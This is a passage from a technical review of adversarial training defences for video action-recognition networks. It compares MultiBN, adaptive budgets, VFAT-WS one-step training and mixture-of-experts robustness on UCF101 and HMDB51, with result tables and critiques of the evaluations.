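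Newer methods continue to reduce the loss of clean accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports higher clean accuracy and higher robustness than the standard methods it builds on, for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a small version of ImageNet. However, *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) describes the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness as hard to handle.

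At a budget of 4, which allows the closest comparison between video and images, Kinfu and Vidal's video network lost 22 points of clean accuracy, from 92.3% to 70.1%, while ImageNet models lost an average of 8.5 points. The video network was also less accurate under attack, at 40.5% compared with the ImageNet average of 46.7%, even though it was tested only against PGD and the image models were tested against the stronger AutoAttack.

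The amount of training data per class may explain much of this. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and CIFAR-100 has 500, and the gap is more than twice as large for CIFAR-100. UCF101 has about 94 training videos per class. These datasets differ in many other ways, but the pattern fits the evidence on overfitting from both photographs and video.

The most effective remedy for photographs, training on generated images, will take a lot of computation to copy for video. Wu and colleagues used 1,000 generated images for every real one. The same ratio for UCF101 would require about 9.5 million generated clips. At 16 frames of 112 × 112 pixels, these would contain 37 times as many pixel values as the 50 million small images, and PGD would have to process them repeatedly. The clips would also need realistic motion, or the network might learn the wrong cues. Training adversarially on real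 videos from Kinetics would be a simpler first test of whether data is the bottleneck. Neither UCF101 study did this, and Kinfu and Vidal used Kinetics-700 only for ordinary pretraining.

*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026), a study of adversarial fine-tuning in large pretrained models that connect images with text, suggests another reason for the loss of clean accuracy on UCF101. Changes to the deep layers were associated with lower clean accuracy because they damaged what the model had learned in pretraining. A method that avoids this damage kept most of the clean accuracy and was more robust than standard adversarial fine-tuning. Kinfu and Vidal's network also relied on pretraining for its 92.3% accuracy, and adversarial fine-tuning may have overwritten some of what it had learned. Freezing the deep layers of a video network during adversarial training would be a simple way to test this explanation.

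## Training against several kinds of attack at once

A video network trained against one attack often has almost no protection against another. In *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020), Lo and Patel trained a large 3D convolutional network on UCF101 against PGD. It classified 49.0% of test videos correctly under PGD, but only 0.6% when the attacker could repaint the border of each frame. They then designed MultiBN to defend against several attacks at once. With MultiBN, the network classified 34.8% of videos correctly under every attack tested, compared with none for an undefended network. Its accuracy on clean videos was about 15 points lower than the undefended network's.

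### Four attacks and how protection transfers

All four of Lo and Patel's attacks take five PGD steps with full access to the model. They differ in which pixels they may change and by how much. These are the limits for a frame of 112 × 112 pixels:

| Attack | Pixels it may change | Share of the frame | Largest change in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | All | 100% | 4 |
| Rectangle | A 30 × 30 block, placed at random in each frame | 7% | 255 |
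| Border | A frame 10 pixels wide | 33% | 255 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 100 pixels, chosen at random in each frame | 0.8% | 255 |

Rectangles and borders represent attacks that someone could make with physical objects, such as a printed sticker. Lo and Patel trained a separate network against each attack and tested each network against all four. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column is union accuracy, the share of videos that a network classifies correctly both unaltered and under every attack.

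| Trained against | Clean | PGD | Rectangle | Border | Salt-and-pepper | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.0 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 0.0 |
| PGD | 78.6 | 49.0 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 67.1 | 0.3 |
| Rectangle | 82.6 | 12.5 | 69.0 | 54.0 | 17.6 | 7.9 |
| Border | 84.6 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 80.5 | 12.2 | 2.1 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 83.5 | 36.9 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 69.5 | 0.2 |

PGD training protected against salt-and-pepper noise almost as well as training on that noise did. Training on rectangles also protected well against borders, but training on borders gave almost no protection against rectangles. This is probably because the border never moves, so a network can learn to ignore the edge of the frame, which doesn't help when the altered pixels are in the middle.

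Protection also transfers fairly well between attacks that change a video in similar ways. In *MultAV* (2020), Lo and Patel multiplied each pixel by its own factor instead of adding to it. The factor could change a pixel's value by up to 4%, so a value of 200 could rise by 8 and a value of 50 by 2. On UCF101, a small 3D network trained on these perturbations classified 47.0% of attacked videos correctly. The same network reached 41.6% when trained on ordinary PGD perturbations and 7.2% when undefended.

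### Average loss or worst loss

An obvious remedy is to train against several attacks together. Lo and Patel tested two ways of doing this, both from earlier work on images. Let Sᵢ be the set of changes that attack i may make. Average-loss training adds up the losses under all the attacks:

min over θ of E[ L(f(x), y) + Σᵢ max over δᵢ in Sᵢ of L(f(x + δᵢ), y) ]

Worst-loss training counts only the most damaging attack on each video:

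min over θ of E[ L(f(x), y) + maxᵢ max over δᵢ in Sᵢ of L(f(x + δᵢ), y) ]

If a video has a loss of 2 under PGD and 5 under the rectangle attack, average-loss training uses both altered copies to update the weights, while worst-loss training uses only the copy with the rectangle. Lo and Patel added the term for the unaltered video, L(f(x), y), to maintain accuracy on unaltered videos.

Worst-loss training matches union accuracy more closely, since a video fails under that metric if any one attack succeeds. It might therefore be the better choice for a defender who cannot predict the attack.

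### How MultiBN works

Lo and Patel blame part of the difficulty on batch normalisation, a standard layer that keeps the numbers inside a network on a steady scale. For each feature z, the layer computes

z′ = γ (z − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are learned. Clean and attacked videos produce features with different means and spreads, so statistics from a mixture of them fit none of them well. MultiBN keeps separate statistics for each kind of input:

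1. It replaces every normalisation layer with three parallel branches, for clean videos, small perturbations and occlusions. The branches share all the other weights of the network.
2. A separate small network, the detector, receives the video and scores it as clean, PGD or rectangle.
3. A function called Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to the scores and turns them into three weights, ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃, which add up to 1. Unlike a hard choice of the top score, this function has a usable gradient.
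4. At each normalisation layer, the network computes the output of all three branches and blends them: ẑ = ρ₁z₁ + ρ₂z₂ + ρ₃z₃.
5. Training minimises the loss on the action label plus 0.1 times the detector's loss, summed over the clean, PGD and rectangle copies of each video.

With weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, for example, the small-perturbation branch dominates the result. Training doesn't include borders or salt-and-pepper noise. Ideally, the detector will match borders with rectangles and salt-and-pepper noise with PGD, and so give most weight to the branch that handles each best.

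### Results on UCF101

Lo and Patel trained all the defences in the next table on PGD and rectangle attacks, and kept the other two attacks out of training to test the defences on unseen attacks. For TRADES, which weights clean accuracy against robustness, they summed the penalty over both training attacks.

| Defence | Clean | PGD | Rectangle | Border | Salt-and-pepper | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
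| None | 89.0 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 0.0 |
| TRADES | 82.3 | 29.0 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 42.2 | 1.9 |
| Worst loss | 72.8 | 32.5 | 31.0 | 5.8 | 49.4 | 5.5 |
| Average loss | 68.9 | 38.1 | 51.4 | 18.5 | 49.6 | 17.3 |
| MultiBN | 74.2 | 44.6 | 58.6 | 44.3 | 53.7 | 34.8 |

MultiBN had twice the union accuracy of average-loss training and 5 points more clean accuracy. Much of its lead comes from the unseen border attack, which limits the union accuracy of the other defences. A defence's union accuracy cannot exceed its lowest accuracy under any one condition, and average-loss training came within about a point of that limit. If errors under the five conditions were independent, MultiBN's union accuracy would be about 5%. It was 34.8%, so videos classified correctly under one attack tend to be classified correctly under the others.

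Worst-loss training did worse than average-loss training even on the two attacks used to train both, possibly because it learns from one attacked copy of each video instead of two. On CIFAR-10 photographs, however, worst-loss training had the higher union accuracy, 33.7% compared with 28.1%, so neither objective is reliably better.

The size of MultiBN's advantage depends on the network and the dataset. On 3D Wide ResNet-50, union accuracy was 37.8% for MultiBN and 3.5% for average-loss training. On HMDB51, MultiBN had the highest union accuracy of the methods compared, but at 5.0% it was too low to be useful, and clean accuracy fell from 65.1% to 51.1%.

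The comparison may also overstate MultiBN's advantage, because at least one of the other methods seems poorly tuned. In Lo and Patel's CIFAR-10 test, TRADES had 71.4% clean accuracy and 14.7% under PGD. Zhang and colleagues had reached 81.7% and 50.6% with the same type of network and about the same budget, though they trained against PGD alone. Adding the rectangle attack to training does not seem to explain the gap, since average-loss training on both attacks reached 86.4% and 47.2%.

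When Lo and Patel chose the correct branch by hand, clean accuracy was 83.7% and union accuracy 40.7%. The automatic version scored 74.2% on clean videos, 9.5 points lower. The detector's wrong choices probably explain only part of this gap, because clean videos in the manual version scored 79.0% even when sent through the branch that handled them worst. Blending the branches, or training them jointly with the detector, may account for the rest.

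### How strong were the attacks?

Kinfu and Vidal criticised the MultiBN experiments for testing only weak attacks. The PGD budget was ε = 4/255, half the usual 8/255. Doubling the budget lowered the accuracy of Kinfu and Vidal's curriculum network by 13 points, and MultiBN's 44.6% would presumably fall as well. The attack also had only five steps, which left few chances to correct earlier ones. With a step of one grey level, which Lo and Patel used in *MultAV*, a pixel needs four of the five steps to reach the limit of the budget.

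Lo and Patel varied the number of attack steps and the attack budgets, and MultiBN stayed ahead of average-loss training throughout. They also ran standard checks for defences that hide their gradients, which MultiBN passed. Multi-step attacks were more effective than single-step ones, white-box attacks were more effective than black-box ones, and accuracy fell to zero when the attack budget was unlimited. A defence that passes these checks may still fail against a better attack.

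A better attack on MultiBN would probably exploit the detector. When Lo and Patel ran the rectangle attack on the small-perturbation branch alone, accuracy was 7.7%, compared with 58.6% for the whole defence. An attacker who could steer rectangle videos into that branch would therefore have much to gain. Lo and Patel tried an adaptive attack of this kind, which maximises the loss on the action label and the detector's loss together:

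max over δ of [ L(f(x + δ), y) + λ · L_det(x + δ) ]

This attack was weaker than the ordinary one, and it got weaker as they put more weight on the detector. They conclude that it fails to break MultiBN. But the ordinary attack already used gradients from the whole defence, including the detector, and the extra term meant the attack had to pursue two goals in the same small number of steps. The result shows that this particular formula doesn't help the attacker, but it is only weak evidence that no attack can fool the detector. A better test would be an attack with many more steps that tries to fool the detector first.

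If the random noise in Gumbel-softmax stays on when the model is in use, it changes the gradient from one step to the next, so the attacker should average the gradient over several draws of the noise.

### A test with the flickering attack left out

Kinfu and Vidal ran their own test with five types of attack. Masked PGD alters a random patch, and the border attack resembles Lo and Patel's. Two frame saliency attacks use gradients to find the most important frames, then perturb them either in a single step or one frame at a time. The flickering attack shifts the colour of whole frames.

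They trained on the first four attack types and left out flickering. For adaptive training, they chose among attack types using the same rule they had used for budgets. The generative variant again cleaned the video before classification. The table gives accuracy on 100 UCF101 videos, averaged over three settings for each attack.

| Defence | Clean | Flickering | Border | Masked PGD | Saliency, one step | Saliency, iterative |
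|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0 | 42.3 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Video compression | 92.6 | 40.3 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 48.6 | 50.0 |
| Adaptive training | 92.6 | 53.1 | 80.2 | 67.5 | 74.4 | 74.9 |
| Generative variant | 79.3 | 58.1 | 86.6 | 81.9 | 85.1 | 86.3 |

Adaptive training raised accuracy by 60 to 80 points on the attacks it had trained on, but by only 11 on flickering. Even that gain is uncertain. For a measured accuracy p on n videos, the usual 95% margin is

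1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.531 and n = 100, the margin of error is about ten points either way. For the difference between two such figures, it is about 14 points, although testing both networks on the same videos may narrow it. The generative variant's gain of 16 points is probably real, but the attacks did not target its generator.

The generative variant was also more accurate under each of the four training attacks than on unaltered video, so these figures cannot be worst-case accuracies. The generator may work best on the perturbed clips it was trained to clean.

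Clean accuracy barely changed with adaptive training, whereas training on PGD over the whole video with varying budgets lowered it to 54.5%. Similarly, in Lo and Patel's results, clean accuracy fell by 4 to 6 points after training on rectangles, borders or scattered pixels, and by 10 points after training on PGD. Defending against attacks confined to part of a video may reduce clean accuracy less, though 100 videos are too few to measure the loss precisely.

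Few researchers have followed up this work. *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) still described research on video defences as limited and listed Kinfu and Vidal's method among the few available. One later defence, from *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain*, has been tested against nine attacks.

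### A worst case over brightness and contrast

Adversarial training can also search over the settings of a photometric transform instead of over pixel values. For a contrast factor c and a brightness shift b, the objective is:

min over θ of E over (x, y) of [ max over c₁ ≤ c ≤ c₂, b₁ ≤ b ≤ b₂ of L( f_θ(m + c(x − m) + b), y ) ]

As before, m is the mean brightness of the frame, and the software clips the result to the valid range. The attacker now controls two numbers per clip instead of hundreds of thousands. If gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to pixel i of the altered clip, the gradients for the two settings are simple sums over the pixels that have not hit the limits of the range:

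∂L/∂b = Σᵢ gᵢ  and  ∂L/∂c = Σᵢ gᵢ (xᵢ − m)

PGD can follow these gradients, but it may not be needed because there are only two settings, contrast and brightness. A ten-by-ten grid covers their range with 100 forward passes. A method from *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), which deals with rotations and shifts of photographs, takes less compute. The method draws ten random transforms for each picture and trains on the one with the highest loss, which makes training about six times slower. Ordinary random augmentation gave no significant protection against the worst rotation or shift.

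Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, trained image networks against hue, saturation, brightness, contrast, rotation and PGD combined. Their attack takes gradient steps on each setting in turn and also searches for the most damaging order. Brightness could shift by up to 51 grey levels, and the contrast factor could range from 0.7 to 1.3, which is much milder than in the corruption benchmarks. Their "contrast" multiplies every pixel value by this factor, an operation called brightness in PyTorch.

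The table gives results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, mostly from Hsiung and colleagues' *Supplementary Material* (2023). "Five combined" means all the attacks except PGD, applied in the most damaging order found.

| Training | Clean | Worst brightness | Worst contrast | Five combined | PGD, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 92.1 | 93.7 | 44.2 | 0.0 |
| PGD | 87.0 | 77.0 | 79.9 | 21.3 | 53.5 |
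| Combined attacks | 82.1 | 80.4 | 79.5 | 66.6 | 46.6 |

The ordinary network was the most accurate when only brightness or contrast changed, so switching to either of the others would reduce accuracy where only mild lighting changes are expected. PGD training made the network more sensitive to brightness changes, which lowered its accuracy by 10 points instead of 3. Noise training had similarly made video networks worse on low contrast.

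Combined training helped when an attack changed several properties at once. On ImageNet, Hsiung and colleagues added brightness and contrast changes to an attack on hue, saturation and rotation. The ordinary network's accuracy fell from 33.4% to 21.1%, while the accuracy of the network with combined training fell from 44.5% to 38.9%.

Searching for the worst settings also worked better than drawing them at random. In Hsiung and colleagues' ablation on a larger CIFAR-10 network, training on random settings gave 47.5% accuracy under the five combined attacks. Training on worst-case settings gave 67.8%, though clean accuracy was 2 points lower. The comparison somewhat favours the worst-case method, because the random changes were fixed before training and so varied less than fresh draws would.

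Other recent work applies related ideas to images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) replaces the brightness formula with a learned model of how brightness varies. Classifiers trained this way on dim pictures of traffic signs did 10 to 20% better than the baselines on bright ones. *Boosting Illuminant Estimation in Deep Color Constancy through Enhancing Brightness Robustness* (2025) searches for the brightness curve that most increases a network's error in estimating the colour of the light, then trains on a blend of the altered picture and the original.

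Nobody seems to have published a video classifier trained against the worst contrast and brightness settings. *Adversarial Augmentation Training Makes Action Recognition Models More Robust* (2024) is the nearest work. Its method freezes the classifier, adjusts the parameters of an augmentation model by gradient ascent to raise the loss, and then trains the classifier on both clean and altered clips, with the alterations becoming harder as training proceeds. Brightness and contrast may be among those parameters, but the aim is to generalise to a different set of videos, not to withstand the worst settings of either.

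The natural version for video would be to train against the flickering attack, which already searches for the worst brightness shift in each frame and colour channel. A 16-frame clip has 48 such shifts, which are too many for a grid search but easy to optimise with PGD. Pony and colleagues left defences to future work. Kinfu and Vidal named flickering as a possible training attack but used it only for testing.

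Such training might reduce clean accuracy less than training on pixel perturbations does. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) proves that training against the worst transform need not lower clean accuracy if knowing which of a picture's transformed versions the camera recorded gives no further information about the label. Brightness in video could easily violate this condition. If most of the bright clips in a dataset show outdoor sports, making a network invariant to brightness removes a useful clue.

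## Faster adversarial training, and training for models made of several experts

Most of the computing time in adversarial training goes into generating the attacks. VFAT-WS, which Wang, Liu and colleagues proposed in *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (2025), saves time by taking one attack step where PGD takes several. It trained a small 3D network on UCF101 in 40 minutes, compared with 102 for ordinary PGD training, and the network was more accurate under attack. But on photographs, one-step training can destroy almost all of a network's robustness within a single epoch while the training figures still look fine. The video results also have problems, because all the networks were weak to begin with and some accuracies under PGD are higher than clean accuracy.

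### The cost of each attack step

Each attack step takes about as much computation as a weight update, so one-step training takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training, and seven-step training about eight times as much. Each step also takes a lot of computation on video, because a 16-frame clip of 112 × 112 pixels has 196 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture. One epoch over the 240,000 training videos of Kinetics-400 would take 1.92 million gradient computations with seven attack steps and 480,000 with one.

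Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found in *Fast is better than free* that adversarial training with FGSM, a one-step attack, can work if the attack starts from random noise and the step is not too long. For years, researchers had thought FGSM useless for training. The table gives the paper's results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of eight grey levels.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time (minutes) |
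|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8, from the unaltered picture | 85.2 | 0.0 | 12.4 |
| One step of 8, random start | 85.3 | 44.0 | 12.3 |
| One step of 10, random start | 83.8 | 46.1 | 12.2 |
| One step of 16, random start | 86.1 | 0.0 | 12.1 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.5 | 50.7 | 68.8 |

In both failures, every pixel value changed by exactly 8, up or down. A step of 8 from the unaltered picture always does this, and so does a step of 16, even from a random start. For example, a change that starts at +3 moves to −13 or +19, and the projection then returns it to −8 or +8. With a step of 10, the same change can end at −7, so the network also trains on perturbations inside the box. Wong and colleagues suggest that the failed networks overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations used in training.

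### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Unlike in ordinary overfitting, the network overfits to a weak attack rather than to the training pictures. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a run in which accuracy under FGSM suddenly rose around epoch 13 on both training and test pictures, while accuracy under ten-step PGD suddenly fell. A different one-step attack led to the same failure.

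Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the collapse more closely by saving the weights of an FGSM-trained network every 100 batches. Between two saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the direction of the training attack and the direction PGD found fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the network was in effect training on clean images.

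The training loss does not push the weights back toward robustness. Pan moved the weights in a straight line from a robust version of the network to a collapsed one. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along the way, but the network lost 69 to 77% of its robustness. Weak tests can also miss the collapse. Measured accuracy rose to 86% under three-step PGD with a step size of two grey levels, while ten-step PGD was defeating the network.

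Pan's remedy uses a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout the collapse. Whenever accuracy under PGD on a held-out set drops by more than a threshold, the software resets the weights to this average. The underlying training method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without the reset and in none of four runs with it. The reset does not work for plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts too. It must be combined with a training method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs for clean and attacked pictures.

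Some one-step methods now come close to PGD training on photographs. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty methods using the same network, data and schedule. On CIFAR-10, the one-step method LIET reached 80.7% clean accuracy and 50.0% under AutoAttack in 43 minutes. PGD training with averaged weights reached 82.4% and 50.5% in 117 minutes. Other methods remained erratic. ELLE averaged 32.5% under AutoAttack with a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs, which suggests that at least one run collapsed.

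### AutoAttack

AutoAttack is a stricter test than a single run of PGD. Croce and Hein (2020) built it from four attacks in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Two of them are improved versions of PGD that address two common reasons why PGD overestimates robustness.

One reason is the fixed step size, which also affected the strength of attacks on video. Auto-PGD starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the search has stalled, it halves the step and restarts from the best perturbation so far.

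The usual loss can also fail. Suppose a network gives three classes scores of 10, 6 and 2. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes none of its decisions, but its probability for the top class becomes 1 to within the computer's precision. The gradient is then zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. One of the two PGD variants therefore uses a ratio that does not depend on the scale of the scores:

−(z_y − largest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

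Here z_y is the score for the true label. With scores of 10, 6 and 2, and the first class as the true one, the ratio is −4/8 = −0.5, and it is still −0.5 after the multiplication. (AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss, which aims at nine wrong classes in turn.)

Of the other two attacks, FAB uses gradients to search for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, and Square Attack is a black-box attack that makes up to 5,000 queries. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published classifiers and, in all but two cases, measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, so a defence that does well on it may still fail against a stronger attack.

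### Moving fine detail between frames

VFAT-WS combines a one-step attack from a random start with changes to the fine detail in each frame. Wang and colleagues argue that video networks rely too much on this detail, which is unstable under attack, and that coarse structure is usually more closely related to the label. A network that relied more on coarse structure should therefore be harder to fool.

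The software splits each frame into a low-frequency part, which it obtains by blurring, and a high-frequency part, which is whatever the blur removed. It then combines the low-frequency part of one frame with the high-frequency part of another. For an offset of N frames, this gives

x′ₜ = blur(xₜ) + [ xₜ₊ₙ − blur(xₜ₊ₙ) ]

where the subscript n stands for N. In tuning, an offset of six frames and a blur filter of width 3 worked best. In this small example, the blur takes half of each pixel's value and a quarter of each neighbour's, repeating the pixels at the ends of the row. An edge between dark and bright moves by one pixel between frames 1 and 7.

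| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Frame 1, low-frequency part | 100 | 125 | 175 | 200 |
| Frame 7 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Frame 7, high-frequency part | −25 | +25 | 0 | 0 |
| New frame 1 | 75 | 150 | 175 | 200 |

The new row is still dark on the left and bright on the right, but the sharp edge has become a slope. A person watching the clip could still recognise the action, whereas a network that relied on the exact edge would do worse.

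VFAT-WS makes a weakly and a strongly altered copy of each clip. The strong copy uses a larger offset and a wider blur, and it also mixes in detail from a different video. One training step then runs as follows:

1. Add random noise within the budget to each copy and take one signed gradient step, which gives an attacked version of each.
2. Compute the classification loss on the weak copy, both with and without its attack.
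3. Measure how far the network's output for each attacked copy differs from its output for the weak copy without an attack.
4. Update the weights to reduce a weighted sum of the three terms.

With the settings that Wang and colleagues chose, the sum is

0.2 · L_class + 0.8 · D(weak attacked, weak) + 0.64 · D(strong attacked, weak)

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of class probabilities differ. It ranges from 0, when they are identical, to about 0.69. An untrained network that guesses evenly among 101 classes has a classification loss of about 4.6, so the label still matters most early in training, despite its small weight. Like the second term in TRADES, the two D terms reward consistent outputs without using the label.

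### Results on UCF101

Wang and colleagues trained every defence for 40 epochs at ε = 8/255 and tested it at ε from 10/255 to 16/255. The table gives results for 3D ResNet-18 at ε = 16/255. OUDefend adds a network meant to restore the attacked video. VFAT-S simplifies VFAT-WS by using only the strong alterations and the one-step attack.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, ε = 16/255 | Training time (minutes) |
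|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 51.10 | 0.77 | – |
| PGD training | 42.53 | 24.51 | 102 |
| Adaptive budgets | 41.10 | 26.15 | 130 |
| OUDefend | 42.42 | 26.15 | 229 |
| VFAT-S | 45.27 | 28.57 | 24 |
| VFAT-WS | 44.51 | 31.32 | 40 |

These percentages all correspond to whole numbers of videos out of 910, so the test set probably had 910 videos, about a quarter of the usual 3,783. If so, VFAT-WS classified 18 more clean videos correctly than PGD training did, a difference that could be due to chance. Under AutoAttack, it classified 62 more correctly, which is well beyond the margin of error.

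VFAT-WS trained 2.6 times as fast as PGD training. The abstract claims a speed-up of nearly 490%, which seems to come from a comparison with the slowest baseline, OUDefend. On a different network, OUDefend took 236 minutes to train and VFAT-WS took 40.

On Video Swin, a transformer, VFAT-WS reached 61.65% clean accuracy, compared with 59.89% for the undefended network and 40.22% for PGD training. An adversarial defence is unlikely to improve clean accuracy by itself, but VFAT-WS also alters the training clips, and random alterations greatly help networks trained from scratch on small datasets. An undefended network trained on the same altered clips would be a fairer baseline, and its clean accuracy might well be higher than 61.65%. On HMDB51, VFAT-WS reached 48.04% clean accuracy, compared with 49.59% for the undefended network.

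Wang and colleagues also tested nine other attacks, which included borders, occluding blocks, salt-and-pepper noise and perturbations of selected frames. These are the average accuracies on UCF101:

| Training | 3D ResNet-18 | Pre-activation ResNet-18 | Video Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 5.8 | 7.4 | 12.6 |
| PGD training | 32.6 | 25.1 | 31.9 |
| Adaptive budgets | 31.7 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
| OUDefend | 31.6 | 31.3 | 31.6 |
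| VFAT-WS | 36.6 | 41.1 | 41.5 |

VFAT-WS had the highest average accuracy on all three networks, by 4 to 10 points. Union accuracy would be a stricter measure, and on 3D ResNet-18 it could be at most 28.8%, the accuracy under the worst of the nine attacks.

In the corruption test on 3D pre-activation ResNet-18, VFAT-WS did better than OUDefend and plain one-step training. The comparison did not include an undefended network, so it does not show that VFAT-WS improves on ordinary training. VFAT-WS might even do worse on fog and low contrast, because it encourages networks to rely on coarse structure, and Yin and colleagues found that such networks tend to lose accuracy on those corruptions.

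### How much of the gain comes from frequency?

An ablation on 3D ResNet-18 measured how much the parts of VFAT-WS contribute. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255 was about 1% without any defence and 4.7% with the weak alterations alone, so moving fine detail between frames gives little protection by itself. One-step training alone reached about 20%, adding the weak alterations raised this to about 27%, and the full method reached about 32%.

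The alterations clearly help one-step training, but the ablation does not show that frequency is the reason. Another alteration of similar strength, such as RandAugment, might work as well. The way the detail moves does matter, since random offsets gave lower clean accuracy and lower accuracy under AutoAttack than an orderly shift. Similarly, independent brightness changes did worse than smooth ones on UCF101.

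The 20% for one-step training alone also suggests that catastrophic overfitting did not ruin the finished network. Wang and colleagues describe a marked decline in its robustness during training, but they measured this with FGSM, and the experiments on photographs showed that accuracy under FGSM can rise during catastrophic overfitting. The D terms may explain some of VFAT-WS's stability, since several of the better one-step methods for photographs include similar penalties.

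### Weak networks and a suspicious PGD test

The undefended 3D ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 51.1%, against 92.3% for the pretrained network of Kinfu and Vidal, and VFAT-WS's 44.5% is 17 points below the clean accuracy of their curriculum network. The advantage of VFAT-WS may shrink on a better network. Static RandAugment raised accuracy on UCF101 by 11 points for a network trained from scratch but by only 1 point for a pretrained I3D, and the alterations in VFAT-WS could also help a pretrained network less. Fine-tuning a pretrained network with VFAT-WS would show whether they do, and one-step training keeps the compute needed fairly low.

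A more serious problem is that some accuracies under PGD exceed clean accuracy. On HMDB51, this happened with all three baseline methods on all three networks. The PGD-trained 3D ResNet-18, for example, scored 26.4% under PGD and 15.7% on clean video. On UCF101, the PGD-trained Video Swin scored 40.22% on clean video, 43.74% under PGD and 49.45% when the attacker could alter the border of the frame.

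Wang and colleagues do not explain this. They call their attacks "RA-PGD" and "RA-AutoAttack" without defining "RA", and they don't link to any code. A difference in the test videos seems unlikely, because the clean and PGD figures for 3D ResNet-18 on HMDB51 both fit a test set of 1,355 videos.

Another possible explanation is that networks trained only on attacked clips handle clean ones badly. Yi and colleagues' contrast-trained network similarly did better on low-contrast video than on normal video. But VFAT-S also seems to train only on attacked clips, and it scored higher on clean HMDB51 video (35.18%) than under PGD (30.63%), so this is at best a partial explanation.

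The PGD attack in the VFAT-WS study was probably also too weak. The study's PGD-trained network scored 42.5% on clean UCF101 video and 38.8% under PGD at 14/255. In a later study with the same first author, an adversarially trained 3D ResNet scored 54.5% on clean video but only 14.7% under PGD at the same budget. The VFAT-WS network also scored higher under AutoAttack, at 26.5% compared with 14.2%, so differences in training may explain part of the gap in PGD accuracy.

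The AutoAttack figures are more believable, since none of them exceeds clean accuracy. VFAT-WS had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack for all three networks on both datasets. This is reasonable evidence that it beats the other defences when all are trained from scratch, although the exact size of its lead is uncertain.

### Routers and experts

The later study, *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), aims to make models cheaper to run rather than cheaper to train. A mixture-of-experts model contains several networks, called experts, each of which turns a clip into class scores. A small extra network, the router, receives the same clip and gives each expert a weight. The model's output is the weighted sum

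F(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and wᵢ(x) is its weight. Wang and colleagues used four experts and a router that selects only one for each clip. The other three do not run, which saves computation.

An attacker can therefore exploit the router as well as the experts. If a perturbation fools one expert but not another, the attack can succeed by making the router choose the expert that is fooled. One mixture given ordinary adversarial training had a clean accuracy of 49.2%. An attack on the router alone, which steered clips towards the expert that the router scored lowest, reduced accuracy to 18.2% at 8/255. A joint attack on the router and the model's final output reduced it to 6.2%.

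*Robust Mixture of Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) had already treated the robustness of routers and experts separately for photographs. Its training method improved robust accuracy by 1 to 4% over ordinary adversarial training of a dense network (one without separate experts), and the model took less than half as much computation to run.

### Training them together

The video method, J-TLAT, divides each epoch into three stages:

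1. Train the router on perturbations that try to change its choice of expert.
2. Attack the router to find the two experts it favours under attack, and train those experts adversarially.
3. Train the whole model adversarially.

In all three stages, the loss includes a penalty for sensitivity to small changes:

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖² / ‖δ‖²

Here g is the router, an expert or the whole model, depending on the stage. The attack searches for a perturbation δ that makes this ratio large, and training then changes the weights to reduce it. For example, if a perturbation of size 0.5 moves the output by 2, the ratio is 16. Reducing that movement to 1 lowers the ratio to 4.

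The table gives results on UCF101 with 3D ResNet experts. All attacks have a budget of 8/255, and the last column gives the number of arithmetic operations in billions.

| Model and training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Joint attack | Cost of running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network, ordinary adversarial training | 54.51 | 24.84 | 23.30 | – | 4.790 |
| Experts, ordinary adversarial training | 49.23 | 19.23 | 21.43 | 6.15 | 1.831 |
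| Experts, adaptive budgets | 49.67 | 23.08 | 22.20 | 0.00 | 1.831 |
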